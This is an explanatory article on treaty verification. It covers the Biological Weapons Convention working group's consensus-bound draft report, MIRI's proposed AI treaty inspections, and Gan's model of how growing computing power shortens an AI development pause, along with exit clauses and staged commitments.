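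The BWC's members are now trying to agree on reforms under the same rule, as the working group they set up in 2022 can adopt its final report only by consensus. Delegates mark passages green once they have accepted them in a formal meeting and yellow if they have accepted them only in informal talks. CBW Events (2025) reported that about half the draft was green on 12 December 2025. By 18 August 2026 the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, put the figure at 90.6%. Three days later, green and yellow text together made up 93.5%.

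These figures measure how much text delegates have accepted, not how close they are to a deal. The text is provisional, and if the report as a whole fails, nobody has to stand by any part of it. On the first day of the August session, a delegate objected to the first yellow paragraph that Meyer tried to turn green. Meyer asked delegations why they had accepted wording in private that they would not accept in public.

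Meyer had also set aside the hardest disputes so that work could continue on the rest. These disputes concern the role of consensus in the new bodies the report would create, the powers of the members' annual meeting, and economic sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that members remain deeply divided over exports of biological materials and equipment. Some want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

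A hypothetical example shows why the last few per cent matter so much. Suppose six disputes remain, and each has an 80% chance of being settled in time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of settling all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. In practice they are linked, because a state may give way on one dispute only if it gets what it wants on another.

CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions. A week before the August session, the two countries' ministers promised to co-operate more closely in international bodies and named the BWC. On the last day, when Pakistan presented compromise wording on a scientific advisory body, Russia asked for brackets around an entire paragraph because it was tied to the principle of consensus, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations.

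The United States also has reservations. It questioned references to legally binding measures and resisted letting donors that are not BWC members, such as the EU, pay into a fund for poorer countries. It also wanted the draft to say that an advisory group "may", rather than "should", report on international co-operation. Late in the session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a paragraph on declarations, and Meyer remarked that the meetings were funny because they could produce agreement between those two.

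A state can block a report without openly vetoing it. In December 2025 CBW Events described a delegation that may have been seeking a better text or using up the time, and an observer in the room could not tell which.

### What the BWC draft would change

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) dates from October 2025, and delegates have revised it several times since. On transparency, it would:

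- give countries more training and technical help with their declarations
- let countries that struggle with the forms submit them in parts until they can complete them
- have the treaty's support unit compile facts from the declarations, so that members can identify trends
- start a review of the forms in 2027 and repeat it in every five-year cycle
- set up a platform for sharing lessons from voluntary visits and similar exercises

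A draft that circulated in December 2025 left out the transparency section, and members proposed putting it back. By the end of the August 2026 session, they had provisionally agreed on all of it.

On verification, the October draft would only create another working group. That group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate alleged violations, and a permanent organisation. Its methods would have to provide "credible evidence of compliance or non-compliance" without harming members' security or commercial interests. The draft also encourages countries to test verification methods with industry and report the results. By August delegates had agreed on most of the list of subjects, but were still divided over whether the new group could discuss legally binding measures.

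The new group would also work by consensus. Under the October draft, it would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Meyer suggested in August that the 2027 conference might have to put some measures into effect immediately to avoid this delay.

The current group's last session is set for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference that created it, warned in August that without agreement the whole process could collapse and return members to where they were in 2021. CBW Events has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum would work better, and suggests the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Working through the Protocol could help investigate attacks but would do less about secret laboratories.

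Consensus can also obstruct a treaty after it takes effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft AI treaty from the research institute MIRI, would let members request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council's first two members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres. Both countries could still investigate with their own intelligence services, as they would without a treaty.

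Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A suspected state would therefore need many allies on the council to block one. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

### How growing computing power could end an AI pause

An agreement can also fail without a political quarrel, because the technology changes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models this problem for a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue their safety research. Their stocks of chips keep growing, and total computing power doubles every six months.

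If the follower secretly resumes development, it can use all the chips it has gathered since the pause began. It would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it resumed at the start, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months after two. At two years, the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

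Gan assumes that about four fifths of the follower's gains at first come from learning from the leader. As the follower catches up, it has less left to learn and must rely more on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

The countries can monitor each other, at a price. In Gan's example each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. If monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average, the chance that a breakout escapes detection for *w* months is e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in the race. Cheating does not pay if

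2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

which means that *mw* must be at least 0.383. The shorter the time *w*, the more monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, and *w* must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by 1.8, so both would rather race.

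The table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
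| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

Safety research helps by making cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable to both sides. The model's range ends at 31.8 months. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, by which time the leader is due to restart, before a cheating follower could catch up. Plan A's would last five years.

The main idea is more convincing than the dates. Gan says there is no evidence on which to base the values assigned to survival and control, and the costs of monitoring are also assumed. Different assumptions change the results considerably. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from the paper's own simulation of a race, the leader at first prefers to do nothing about cheating, because racing would be too dangerous. In that case, cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

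Being overtaken also need not be the decisive loss it is in the example. In Gan's simulation of a secret breakout at the start of the pause, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something important while ahead.

At Gan's values, monitoring deters cheating in the model even though it would catch a breakout in time in only about 32% of cases. A government that feared losing everything would want better odds.

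Gan also leaves out the harm to security from giving a rival access, because the model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If what a rival learned from monitoring raised each country's costs by half, the countries would need at least 10.3 months to respond, and cooperation would fail shortly before month 6. Better shielding could therefore extend a pause in the same way as cheaper equipment.

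### Review dates and exit terms

An AI agreement with a fixed detection standard would get weaker over time. Gan gives the example of a rule that monitors must detect a breakout within a year. If a follower broke out in month 12 and monitors detected it ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the detection. The parties could tighten the standard on agreed dates or plan an earlier restart.

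Those reviews would have to be frequent. The BWC's members review their treaty every five years. At Gan's rate of growth, computing power would double ten times in that period, making it about 1,000 times larger.

Negotiators also have to decide what happens if a review ends in disagreement. If the limits lapse unless everyone votes to keep them, a single objector can end the agreement. If they stay unless everyone votes to relax them, a state that wants more freedom can only leave or cheat. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, proposes a compromise for a limit on the size of AI training runs. The limit would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it safely. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

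None of the past treaties Finke examined defined success, but they usually set out how a dissatisfied member could leave. The 1991 START treaty required six months' notice, New START and the BWC three months, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty two years. Finke suggests four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. The main purpose of such a clause would be to let members respond if a country outside the agreement started catching up.

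Advance notice of withdrawal also gives rivals more time to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly broke out in month 18 would catch up in 7.1 months. If it instead gave four months' notice and stayed paused until month 22, it would then need a little over six months to catch up, so the leader would have about ten months in total. This works only if inspectors can stay until the last day of the notice period, so the exit clause should say that they can.

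An AI agreement should also cover partial exits. Russia stopped New START's inspections and data exchanges without formally leaving the treaty, and the United States then had to decide for itself which duties to drop. An AI agreement could let one side suspend inspections if the other did, but require both to keep reporting dangerous accidents. Launch notices continued in this way because they came from a separate 1988 agreement. Such a clause could not force an angry government to comply, but it would let that government protest without cutting off every source of information.

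### Technical work before a treaty

Scientists can often keep working together when their governments cannot agree. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the main disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share earthquake data to detect nuclear tests. Its mandate did not include deciding whether a test ban could be verified, so governments could take part without committing to a ban.

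American, British and Soviet talks on a full test ban broke down in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but the scientists carried on. They held a worldwide trial of their data exchange in 1984, when relations were very poor, and larger ones in the 1990s. When governments negotiated a full ban between 1994 and 1996, they had a tested design for a monitoring network.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Despite this, the treaty's monitoring network has so far kept operating, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

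The experts who used earthquake records to detect explosions had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because those records reveal few other military secrets. A realistic trial of AI monitoring might expose how a laboratory trains its models. Researchers could avoid this risk at first by working with publicly available models and ordinary rented chips.

### Commitments in stages

A state risks less if it can commit itself gradually. Suppose it would lose 40 if it disclosed everything at once and its rival gave nothing in return. If the two sides split the disclosures into eight equal steps and took turns, the state would risk only 5 before it found out whether its rival was reciprocating.

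MIRI's proposal includes a plan to build up to its full treaty in stages. The BWC draft applies the same idea through partial declarations, which are for governments held back by a lack of staff rather than a lack of trust. The United States and China might first report accidents, then give notice of large training runs, and allow inspections of data centres only after they had kept the earlier promises for some time. If relations then broke down, they might stop the inspections but continue to report accidents.

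In practice, the steps are rarely equal. The most sensitive places usually come last, so a state can get credit for the early steps and stop before the one its rival cares about most. In the 1990s Russia opened its civilian biological institutes to British and American visitors, but never its military laboratories.
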